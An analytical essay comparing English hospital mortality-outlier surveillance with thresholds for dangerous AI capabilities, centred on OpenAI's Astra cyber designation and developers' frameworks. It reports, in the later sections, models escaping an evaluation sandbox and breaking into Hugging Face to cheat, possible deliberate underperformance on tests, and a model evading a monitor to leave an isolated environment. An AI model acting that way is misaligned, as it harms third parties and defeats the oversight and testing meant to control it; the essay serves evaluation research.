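# Setting alarm thresholds for dangerous AI capabilities with methods from hospital performance monitoring

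## Hospital outlier surveillance and dangerous capability evaluations

Hospital outlier surveillance means routinely comparing each hospital's deaths with the number expected for the patients it treated, then questioning the hospitals that stand out. A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could enable severe harm, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. In both, when a result is higher than expected, someone must decide whether to act on it, check it or dismiss it.

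In April 2026, the medical director of the Queen Elizabeth Hospital in King's Lynn, in the east of England, disputed national statistics on deaths among its patients. The statistics predicted 1,255 deaths over a year, and about 1,600 occurred, according to QOSHE's *Norfolk hospital disputes data showing it is one of country's deadliest NHS* (2026). The hospital had a backlog in clinical coding, the work of turning patients' notes into the standard codes that the statistics rely on. The argument was that the records therefore understated how complex the patients' conditions were.

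In August 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, also had a high result. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Astra, a model it had not yet released, did so well in early tests that the company could not rule out the most serious level of cyberattack ability in its own rules. OpenAI paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls, but continued testing. It acted on a provisional result, whereas the hospital contested its number, and neither response is obviously right or wrong from the number alone.

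### What a dangerous capability evaluation measures

In the simplest evaluations, testers give a model a set of tasks. A trial is one attempt at one task, usually scored as a pass or a fail, and the success rate is the share of passes. In a typical example from Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the model attempted hard cybersecurity challenges, pitched at the level of an experienced professional. It solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in an older set but completed none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish.

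Whether a score of 11 out of 12 is dangerous depends on what the developer is worried about. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer's or regulator's rules require stronger safeguards, and developers generally describe it in words. A model reaches Google's threshold for cyberattacks if it helps attackers enough, in high-impact attacks, to add expected harm "at severe scale". That definition doesn't include a score. To connect test scores to the threshold, Google took more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years, asked experts what each step had cost the attackers, and estimated how far AI could reduce that cost.

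An alert threshold is an evaluation score set below the capability threshold. It exists because developers test at intervals, and a model that falls just short today may have a successor that passes the capability threshold before the next test. How far below it should be set therefore depends on how fast models are improving and how often the developer tests them. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's rulebook for these risks, provides for more frequent tests or a changed alert threshold if progress shrinks the margin. It also allows expert judgement to count towards an alert, so in practice an alert does not depend only on a score. Gemini 3 Pro met the alert threshold for cyberattacks, but Google concluded that it had not reached the capability threshold. That result is an alert, the lower of two signals, which calls for checking, whereas an alarm calls for protective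 action.

In *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes three common approaches to evaluation. The least demanding is to check whether a new model scores below an older one already judged safe enough to release. A more demanding approach tests for a particular skill whose absence experts think holds attackers back, such as laboratory technique. The most direct is to simulate a large part of an attack, with some participants using the model and some not, and measure how much more often the first group succeeds, though somebody still has to interpret the result.

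### How English hospital surveillance works

In the National Health Service (NHS), each hospital trust runs one or more hospitals. Analysts estimate each patient's risk of death from the patient's condition and characteristics on admission, then add up these risks to get the trust's expected number of deaths. If 1,000 patients each had a 3% risk, the expected number would be 30. The hospital standardised mortality ratio (HSMR) is observed deaths divided by expected deaths, times 100, so 39 deaths among those patients would give an HSMR of 130.

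The official NHS indicator works on the same principle and also counts deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital. NHS England's *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* (2026) covers 118 trusts and 282,000 deaths in the year to March 2026. Deaths were higher than expected at 11 trusts, lower at 8 and within the expected range at 99. Five of the 11 high trusts had also been high the year before. NHS England describes a high value as a "smoke alarm" that needs further investigation. It warns that the gap between observed and expected deaths is not a count of avoidable deaths, and that a value within the expected range is not proof of good care.

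Yearly totals for whole trusts are a blunt tool, since a failing heart unit can disappear into a good average. A second system looks at narrower groups of patients every month. Its origins lie in work that researchers at Imperial College London did for the public inquiry into children's heart surgery at Bristol, according to *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*. Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018), in *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, describe how it runs:

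- The Imperial team tracks deaths in 122 diagnosis and procedure groups at every non-specialist acute trust, meaning those that provide general hospital care, including emergencies. It uses a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which adds up evidence over successive results and signals when the total passes a limit.
- The team sets the limit so that a false signal has a 0.1% probability over the preceding 12 months.
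- A person reviews each signal. The team holds back those with fewer than five expected deaths, and repeats of an alert sent within the previous nine months.
- The rest go by letter to the trust's chief executive, with the chart and the figures behind it.
- The Care Quality Commission (CQC), the national regulator, receives a copy of every alert and may ask the trust to investigate and reply.

Between April 2007 and October 2016 the system generated 860 alerts, and Imperial sent 654 of them to trusts. An early set of alerts helped trigger the investigation of Stafford Hospital. The Mid Staffordshire trust, which ran the hospital, had repeatedly attributed its high death rates to clinical coding.

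The regulator also ran its own scan. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012), the fullest account of the methods, reports that this scan produced about 30 alerts a quarter. Staff checked every alert from either system for record-keeping quirks and for differences between patients that the statistics had missed, before deciding whether to approach the trust. They pursued 42 of 85 alerts in the year to July 2008.

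### False alarms, missed alarms and where they come from

A false alarm flags a hospital whose care is sound or a model that lacks the capability being tested, while a missed alarm is a failure to flag a real problem. With the same data, moving the alarm threshold makes one error less common and the other more common. Reducing both requires better data, and the kind of improvement needed depends on the source of the error.

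Some of it is chance variation, which remains even if the underlying risk stays constant. Spiegelhalter and colleagues found it helpful to argue that targets should concern the underlying risk patients face, which the actual number of cases measures only imperfectly. Gemini 3 Pro's score of zero out of 13 is likewise an imperfect measure of its underlying capability. A model with a one-in-ten chance of solving each challenge, given one attempt at each, would still score zero about a quarter of the time (0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25). More trials on more tasks would reduce that uncertainty.

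Systematic error pushes results in the same direction every time, so collecting more data of the same kind doesn't reduce it. At King's Lynn, deaths exceeded the expected 1,255 by about 345. Chance alone would typically shift such a count by about 35, the square root of 1,255. Hospital death counts vary more than this simple rule allows, but chance is still an unlikely explanation, and the argument was rightly about coding and care. For AI models, the Frontier Model Forum warns that a low score may reflect a model's refusal to engage with the questions or deliberate underperformance, and running more trials might not correct for either.

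### How the parts correspond

| Role in the alarm system | Hospital surveillance | Dangerous capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Thing under watch | Hospital | AI model |
| Result | Death rate | Success rate on tasks |
| Point of comparison | Expected deaths | Standard: an external target or an expected value |
| Step that makes the comparison fair | Risk adjustment | Elicitation |
| Who follows up | Regulator | Developer's safety team or outside evaluator |

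The fourth row is the loosest match. Risk adjustment corrects a hospital's expected deaths for how ill its patients were. Elicitation is the effort put into drawing out a model's full ability, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Both are meant to keep an irrelevant factor, such as the mix of patients or the tester's lack of effort, from driving the result. But risk adjustment changes the expected number, whereas elicitation changes the observed one. Poor risk adjustment tends to cause false alarms, because a hospital whose patients are sicker than the records show will look worse than it is. Weak elicitation tends to cause missed alarms, because it makes a capable model look harmless.

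No one appears to have applied hospital outlier methods to dangerous capability evaluations, so the comparison is an inference from how each system works. The closest work, *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026), proposes monitoring AI systems already in use with the tools of industrial quality control. The monitor would compute a score from each interaction, learn how the score normally behaves, and raise an alarm when a running statistic passes a limit chosen to control false alarms. Hospital CUSUM charts belong to the same family of methods. However, Xie addresses drift in measures such as error rates and refusals, not whether a new model has crossed a capability threshold. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons for AI testing from transport, aerospace and pharmaceuticals, including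 the databases in which doctors and patients report drug side effects.

### Where the comparison breaks

Spiegelhalter and colleagues thought their methods would apply far beyond healthcare, in settings with many comparable units. England had about 160 acute hospital trusts when they wrote, enough to estimate what is normal and how widely normal hospitals differ. Frontier AI has only a few developers; the Frontier Model Forum names six with published safety frameworks. A developer can compare a new model with older ones, but there are few of these, and they are not interchangeable because each was meant to outperform the last.

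A hospital chart starts from the assumption that nothing has changed, and a signal is evidence against that assumption. For a new AI model, the assumption is usually false before testing begins, so a chart designed to detect change would signal at almost every release. The developer needs to know how close the model has come to a fixed threshold, which makes the choice of threshold far more important.

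Death rates also measure harm more directly than evaluation results do. A death rate is an imperfect guide to the quality of care, but the deaths have happened, and investigators can pull the case notes. In the cases Cecil and colleagues studied, hospitals that did so reviewed a median of 24 patients per alert. An evaluation is a proxy for harm that has not occurred and may never occur, and Google calls such tests "often highly uncertain proxies for actual harm". The gap between test results and actual harm is clearest in biology, where *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares two results. In one study, non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, which tested models from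 mid-2025, AI had no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work. A threshold based on the written protocols would therefore have triggered an alert that the laboratory results would not have.

Hospital surveillance is slow compared with AI development. The Imperial system took a median of 15 weeks to send the letter after a death rate crossed the limit. A developer can retrain a model within weeks, and CSIS cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, that the length of cyber tasks models can complete alone has been doubling every few months. At that pace, a 15-week delay could cover most of a doubling. Chance variation ought to be easier to deal with in AI, because an evaluator can repeat a test as many times as the budget allows, while a hospital can't repeat a year of patient care.

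Systematic error is probably harder to handle in AI evaluations than in hospital monitoring, partly because the model being tested can interfere with the test. Hospitals can miscode their patients, but in an AI evaluation the model itself can also cheat. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat. A score obtained that way is weak evidence of how well the models could do the set tasks, although the break-in is strong evidence of what they can do to a real company's systems.

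## How AI developers and regulators set capability thresholds now

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all describe their capability thresholds in words, and people use test scores as evidence to judge whether a model fits the description. A few of the descriptions contain numbers. For instance, OpenAI's top level for AI that improves AI includes producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, but this is a speed of research that no single test measures.

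### Google's alerts and Anthropic's risk reports

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds "critical capability levels". It also sets alert thresholds, which it compares with the results of tests called "early warning evaluations". When a model reaches an alert threshold, DeepMind assesses it more widely, as it did with Gemini 3 Pro for cyberattacks. Version 3.1 of DeepMind's framework, from April 2026, added "tracked capability levels" alongside the critical ones.

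Under earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a model was either over a capability threshold or under it, and crossing one obliged the company to have specified safeguards in place. Version 3, from February 2026, puts much less weight on that yes-or-no question. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports, in which it argues for an overall level of risk based on what its models can do, how people might use them to cause harm, and what safeguards are in place.

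When it announced the change, Anthropic said its thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more capable models were available by the time it ended. To assess AI research ability, the company had come to rely partly on a survey of its own staff. It also argued that one company alone might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards.

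Chris Painter of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, told TIME magazine that without binary thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. This is a real drawback, because in an overall judgement other evidence can outweigh a bad result that would have crossed a fixed threshold. But a fixed threshold is little help when nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it, and Anthropic said it had reached that point.

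### What the law requires

Neither of the two main legal regimes sets a threshold score. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Developers who sign it must define measurable tiers of risk in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. They must also allow a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable.

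California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses its thresholds for identifying models that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk partly by scale, as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developer must work out which capabilities would create that risk, and could comply with thresholds written entirely in words. The EU code is stricter because it requires measurable tiers, though the developer still chooses the measure.

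OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices fit both regimes. When introducing the document in May, OpenAI (2026) called its older Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In practice, then, OpenAI follows the law using thresholds that it wrote for itself.

### OpenAI's two levels and who applies them

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. Critical also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model, but it doesn't prohibit release.

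OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, recommends what safeguards a model needs. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which accompanied the April 2025 revision, the group reviews the reports on a model, assesses the risk that remains after safeguards and advises on whether deployment is safe enough. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. A score therefore doesn't trigger any action by itself, because the group has to recommend the action and executives who are also responsible for the company's commercial success have to approve it.

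It is somewhat unclear who does the underlying work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

For cyberattacks, a model can reach Critical in either of two ways. It can find zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) and turn them into working exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", without human help. Or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish against hardened (specially protected) targets, given only a broad goal. Much depends on the words "many" and "hardened", and OpenAI attaches no number to either. An early critique of the 2025 revision, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, described the High level for cyber as vague and the Critical level as sounding "extremely high".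 Less than a year and a half after the revision, OpenAI judged that one of its models had reached Critical.

### Where OpenAI does use numbers

In biology, OpenAI comes much closer to using numerical rules. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, gives an "indicative threshold" for each of eight current biology tests, meaning a score that counts as evidence that a model may have reached a capability level. Four tests are for the High level, which concerns helping novices create known threats, and four are for the Critical level, which includes helping experts develop new ones.

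| Level | Test | Basis of the indicative threshold | Threshold | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | About the 80th percentile of 36 experts | 31% | 63.1% |
| High | Errors in published lab protocols, 108 questions | 80th percentile of 19 experts | 54% | 45.4% |
| High | Hands-on and obscure knowledge, 60 questions | Most common expert answers | 80% | 90.0% |
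| High | Errors in unpublished protocols, 156 questions | 80th percentile of 12 experts | 36.4% | 63.5% |
| Critical | Packaging of altered virus shells | Expert guidance | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Critical | Effects of mutations on a human protein | Internal discussion, survey of 14 experts | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Critical | Cell entry by bat coronaviruses | Internal discussion, survey of 14 experts | 0.75 | 0.45 |
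| Critical | Evolution of viruses that infect bacteria (lower is better) | Data-based baseline, internal discussion, survey of 14 experts | 9.40 | 12.58 |

The scores for High in the table count every refusal as a correct answer, because a model trained to decline dangerous questions might know the answers. This changes the result on the third test, where Astra answered 63.3% of the questions correctly, below the threshold of 80%, and passes only when its refusals count as correct. Because Astra passed three of the four tests, OpenAI concluded that it should treat the model as High "precautionarily", and added that laboratory studies might still change the conclusion. It gave no rule for how many of the four tests a model must pass. Without the adjustment for refusals, Astra would have passed two, and it isn't clear what OpenAI would have done then.

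The thresholds for High are at least based on human performance, although the data can be thin. With 12 experts, the 80th percentile depends on the scores of two or three people. The thresholds for Critical are based mostly on opinion, and OpenAI writes that setting one "is difficult" for three of the four tests. Astra reached none of the four thresholds, which was the basis for deciding that it did not need Critical safeguards in biology. That decision is a rule-out, a conclusion that a model lacks a dangerous capability, and it can be no more reliable than the thresholds used to make it.

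These numbers also go out of date quickly. OpenAI thinks two of the tests for High may be saturated, meaning models now score too well on them to be told apart, and it is considering dropping both. It is already retiring two of the three tests it previously used for Critical.

### Astra and the cyber threshold

OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra's cyber abilities on the night of 6 August 2026, after a few days of internal evaluations and some expert assessments. The next day it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. It paused work that fell short of its new security controls and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation. Automated monitors read the model's written reasoning and could call in a security response to interrupt it. OpenAI also promised to have government agencies and outside safety organisations test the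 model. The framework requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level, so OpenAI was applying at least some of that level's requirements before deciding that Astra had reached it.

An incident and Astra's evaluation scores both contributed to OpenAI's training slowdown that summer, so the capability threshold doesn't account for all of it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company paused certain frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face, so that it could strengthen the isolation and monitoring of its training systems. It held back some larger runs for future versions of Astra for longer. These runs used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. OpenAI restarted the large frontier run on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place, but kept some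 smaller experimental runs on hold.

The incident also exposed a weakness in tying safeguards to estimates of capability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. The monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity and adds about 20% to the computing cost. This extra cost makes it tempting to monitor only the models thought to be dangerous, which works only if the company's estimate of the danger is right.

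On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model it had placed there. It released the model two days later. The public version refuses most advanced cyber work. A small group of testers got access to those abilities first, and vetted defenders were to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit under standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. The safeguards restrict what users can get from the model without reducing its underlying capability. OpenAI accepted that the limits would also block some legitimate work on fixing security flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

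### Which evidence moved the judgement

OpenAI had published no score that would have made Astra Critical. The definition of Critical contains none, and the system card gives an indicative threshold in its discussion of biology but none for any of the cyber tests. OpenAI wrote only that its investigation "all together" had led to the conclusion. But some of the evidence is much more relevant to the definition than the rest.

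Astra's most eye-catching score, 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort tested, is probably its least informative. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far the model gets towards taking control of the program. The flaws were public, so Astra's training data may have included them. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one it recalled. The test also can't measure how far a model's ability exceeds the level needed for a perfect score.

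OpenAI responded by building a version with 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra again took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two zero-days that nobody had planted. This is better evidence because Astra couldn't have remembered the flaws from its training data. In another internal test, modelled on the kind of software OpenAI uses to contain its models, Astra broke 10 of 22 targets and Sol broke one.

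The evidence closest to the threshold's wording came from experts who had Astra attack real, hardened software. They gave it a goal, the source code and standard tools, and let it run up to 64 subordinate agents. They supervised for safety and checked the results but could not offer ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser. The experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also attacked the core of a hardened operating system and went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control within 12 hours.

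Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, had more mixed results. Its FrontierCyber suite uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for Sol, and its successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the top category, Elite, and fewer than half of the Medium and Hard ones.

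The designation seems reasonable, although a sceptic could fairly argue that the evidence falls short of the definition. The threshold requires "many" successful attacks on hardened systems, and OpenAI describes two in its own expert-led tests. The outside tester found none on targets that it considered fully hardened. But the company's experts ran long attempts on a few targets, and a model that gets through both a browser and an operating system in under two days each is unlikely to be limited to those two. This is still a judgement about how far a handful of demonstrations generalise. There was no numerical rule, so another company with the same results could have stayed at High without breaking one.

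The lack of a fixed trigger had one advantage here. If OpenAI had named a score on ExploitBench in advance, possible contamination would have cast doubt on the result just when a decision was due. If it had named a share of FrontierCyber, it would have had to guess months earlier what share of a new test corresponds to "many hardened systems". But outsiders can't check whether OpenAI applied its threshold consistently, or know what result would have led it to the opposite conclusion.

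### Acting when a capability cannot be ruled out

OpenAI's step on 7 August follows a practice that is now fairly well established. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards against biological and other weapons because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, although it had not determined that the model had done so. OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology by the same reasoning.

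Acting when a developer "cannot rule out" a capability reverses the burden of proof. Weak or unfinished testing then brings action forward, whereas it would delay action under a rule that waits for a demonstrated capability. A developer that thinks its model is safe therefore has a reason to test better. The "cannot rule out" rule also suits tests that can only underestimate capability. OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound, since stronger elicitation might bring out more. The rule also lets developers act early. OpenAI had new controls on Astra 25 days before it was ready to make the designation.

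English hospital surveillance has the opposite default. A high death rate leads to questions, but the hospital normally carries on as before while staff check the data. This default is easier to defend for hospitals than for AI models, because restricting a sound hospital can harm patients, while holding back an unreleased model for a few weeks mostly delays the developer and costs it money. This argument is an inference from how the two systems work, and it is weaker once a model is in wide use and people depend on it.

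No test can exclude a capability completely, so "cannot rule out" is meaningful only relative to a level of confidence, and neither company specified one for these decisions. The phrase also becomes uninformative as models improve, because once every model passes the quick tests, the developer can't rule out the capability in any of them. The precaution then applies to all of them, including some that pose little risk. Anthropic was in roughly that position in biology when it rewrote its policy.

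### The rewrite of OpenAI's framework

On 18 August, between the provisional finding and the designation, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, it did so because models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds imagined in the framework, most of which dates from 2023. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December, so the framework it used for Astra still seems to be in force.

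OpenAI's publications since then concern safeguards at each stage more than thresholds. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI called this an aspiration and wrote that it was still working on a framework to codify the practices. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out separate protections for research, internal use and public release. If the new framework follows these documents, some safeguards would apply to a model at every stage, and less would depend on detecting when it crosses a threshold.

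*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and use it to inform shared safety standards. A model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Log-perplexity is the average of −log p over a text, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower values mean better prediction, which Pachocki regards as the main source of surprising new abilities. He expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, but he does not propose that range as a limit. The limits he has in mind would combine perplexity with other measurements, and developers would commit not to cross them until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

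Average loss per token is an attractive measure because every developer already tracks it during training, and it doesn't depend on anyone having thought of the right dangerous task to test. But it isn't comparable between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000, but one divides it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700. Their averages are 0.77 and 0.59, so the second looks much closer to a fixed limit although it is no better at prediction. Dividing total loss by the number of characters instead would remove that distortion. Developers would still have to agree on which text to use and work out how a given level of prediction relates to the ability to break into a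 hardened system.

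## What a score is compared with, and what can distort it

A test score is high or low only in relation to a standard. The standard can be an external target, such as the expert scores behind some of OpenAI's biology thresholds, or an expected value calculated from the results of similar hospitals or models. English hospital surveillance uses expected values because nobody knows from first principles how many of 1,000 pneumonia patients should be expected to die, and the national record is the best available guide. AI evaluators could likewise flag any model that scores well above its peers, but this method would miss the most important danger.

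### Why an average of peers fails for AI

The average hospital's performance changes over time. The HSMR for all English hospitals fell from 115 in 2002 to 67 in 2011, according to *Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?* It could move that far from 100 only because the expected risks were held fixed. If analysts had recalculated the risks from each year's deaths, the national figure would have stayed at 100. A hospital that scored 100 in both years would have gone from better than average to about 50% worse than average (100/67 ≈ 1.5). Heijink, Koolman and colleagues (2008) found in *Measuring and explaining mortality in Dutch hospitals* that the Dutch average also fell every year from 2003 to 2005. Some of these falls may reflect changes in record-keeping. But to the extent that hospitals really improve, a standard that follows the average becomes stricter, which suits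 a regulator.

A standard that follows the average becomes laxer as AI models improve. Suppose five developers' models solve between 10% and 14% of a set of hacking tasks in January, and their successors solve between 60% and 64% in December. No model is more than a few points from the average of its peers, so a system that looks for outliers raises no alarm all year, even if the ability becomes dangerous at 40%. A fixed target of 40% would have caught all five successors, and so would a badly chosen one of 30% or 50%.

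Evaluators still judge models by comparing them with their peers, usually when direct measurement has failed. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and could not get an estimate of its software ability that it considered robust. It nevertheless concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. This is a reasonable argument about one model, provided the state of the art is well short of the threshold. It gets weaker each time evaluators reuse it, because small advances from one model to the next can add up to a large one. In the same month, METR described Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 as a roughly "on-trend" advance, where the trend is one of rising capability.

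Comparing a model with its peers is more useful for checking the test than for judging how dangerous the model is. If a new model scores far below others that seem equally capable, the testing has probably gone wrong.

### How expected deaths depend on the records

Analysts usually estimate each patient's risk of death by logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

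Here p is the patient's risk of death, each x is a recorded fact about the patient, and each b is a weight estimated from national or regional data. The facts include age, main diagnosis, other illnesses, length of stay and route of admission (Scott, Brand and colleagues, 2011, *Using hospital standardised mortality ratios to assess quality of care*).

The expected number of deaths is the sum of these risks, so an illness can raise it only if someone records the illness. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have heart failure. Each patient's other characteristics give a 5% risk of death, and heart failure doubles the odds of death, which raises the risk to about 9.5%. The expected number of deaths is about 54.5 if the hospital codes the heart failure and 50 if it doesn't. If 55 patients die, the HSMR is 101 if the heart failure is coded and 110 if it isn't, even though the patients and their care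 are the same.

At the Shrewsbury and Telford trust in the west of England, the hospital standardised mortality ratio (HSMR) rose from 99 to 118 in a single year, 2009/10. Mohammed and Stevens (2013), in *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio*, plotted observed and expected deaths separately. The rise was mainly at one of the trust's two hospitals, where expected deaths had fallen because staff were coding patients' illnesses in less depth. A reader who saw only the ratio would have concluded that more patients were dying. Separate plots are easy to make and show which of the two numbers changed.

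Coding depth usually matters less than this. Leaving other illnesses out of the calculation altogether changes the HSMR by more than five points in only 16% of trusts, according to a finding cited in *Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?* Mistakes about which patients to count can distort a score more. *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance* compared hospitals' coded data with a review of the patients' charts. The codes captured a typical risk factor in only about half of the patients who had it. Even so, when the researchers used the right sepsis cases, death rates adjusted with these codes correlated closely with the rates from chart review (0.91). When they also relied on the codes to identify who had sepsis, the correlation fell to 0.09, which is almost no relationship.

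Even accurate records can distort a score, because the same recorded fact can mean different things in different places. An essay on the Mid Staffordshire inquiry in the London Review of Books gives the example of a hospital in an area where many people have no family doctor. Relatively healthy patients come in through its emergency department, but the formula assigns them the extra risk of an average emergency admission. This makes the hospital's expected deaths too high and its HSMR too low. The choice of formula also affects the score. Scott and colleagues describe an American comparison of four common risk models at 83 hospitals. Of the 28 hospitals that one model classed as having higher than expected mortality in 2006, 12 had lower than expected mortality under at least one of the others.

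Even a perfect risk model compares a hospital only with the average for its own mix of patients. *Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio*, a paper on the method of adjustment, points out that two hospitals' ratios are therefore not always comparable with each other. In this invented example, both hospitals lose 2% of their low-risk patients, where the national average is 1%, and 10% of their high-risk patients, which matches the national average:

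| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk patients | 900 | 100 |
| High-risk patients | 100 | 900 |
| Expected deaths | 19 | 91 |
| Observed deaths | 28 | 92 |
| HSMR | 147 | 101 |

The hospitals are equally good at treating each kind of patient, but only A would attract attention. A model's average score has the same weakness if developers use different mixes of easy and hard tasks.

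### Palliative care coding

Palliative care relieves the symptoms of patients whom doctors don't expect to cure. It makes little sense to blame a hospital when such patients die, so the HSMR described in the London Review of Books leaves them out. Hospitals can therefore lower the ratio without saving anyone, by recoding patients who died as palliative. A hospital with 200 deaths against 180 expected has an HSMR of 111. Suppose it recodes 40 of the dead, to whom the formula had given an average 30% risk of dying. Observed deaths fall by 40 but expected deaths fall by only 12, so the HSMR drops to 95 (160/168).

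After a consultancy advised the Medway trust in Kent that it was underusing the code for palliative care, the share of deaths coded as palliative went from zero to 40% within three months, and later reached 50%. The trust's HSMR fell dramatically. At Mid Staffordshire, which had also blamed coding for its high death rates, the share rose from zero to 34% in less than a year, and the HSMR fell below 100 for the first time since 1997. The public inquiry found no evidence of a deliberate attempt to rig the figure.

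Recoding can also correct a real error, and the size of the change in the score doesn't show whether it did. Scott and colleagues report that a case review at one British hospital classed 37% of admissions as end-of-life care, where the codes had shown 22%. The correction lowered the hospital's HSMR from 105 to 68. At a Canadian hospital, removing palliative patients lowered the HSMR from 148 to 55. Because one administrative category can make the same hospital look alarming or excellent, a regulator has to read case notes to know which description is closer to the truth.

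### What lowers a model's score without lowering the danger

Weak elicitation is the simplest reason a dangerous model might get a low score. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a task in one attempt. If attempts are independent, an attacker who can make ten attempts and recognise a success will succeed about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). An evaluator who allows a single attempt will measure 10% on average, and repeating the evaluation will only make that estimate more precise. Time limits have the same effect. Astra needed 29 hours to produce its first working attack on a browser, so a test that stopped after a day would have recorded a failure.

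Refusals lower scores too, and evaluators disagree about how to count them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, could get out of a simulated isolated environment without alerting a monitor. The model refused in 64% of runs, although AISI was testing a version with its safeguards switched off. The Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that 45% of the attempts the model did make in the weakest environment succeeded. AISI left refusals out of that figure. If the 64% also holds for the weakest environment, counting refusals as failures would have given about 16%. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers in its biology tests. Leaving refusals out seems the best default for estimating what an attacker could get from a model after bypassing its refusals, but it assumes that the refused runs would have gone like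 the others.

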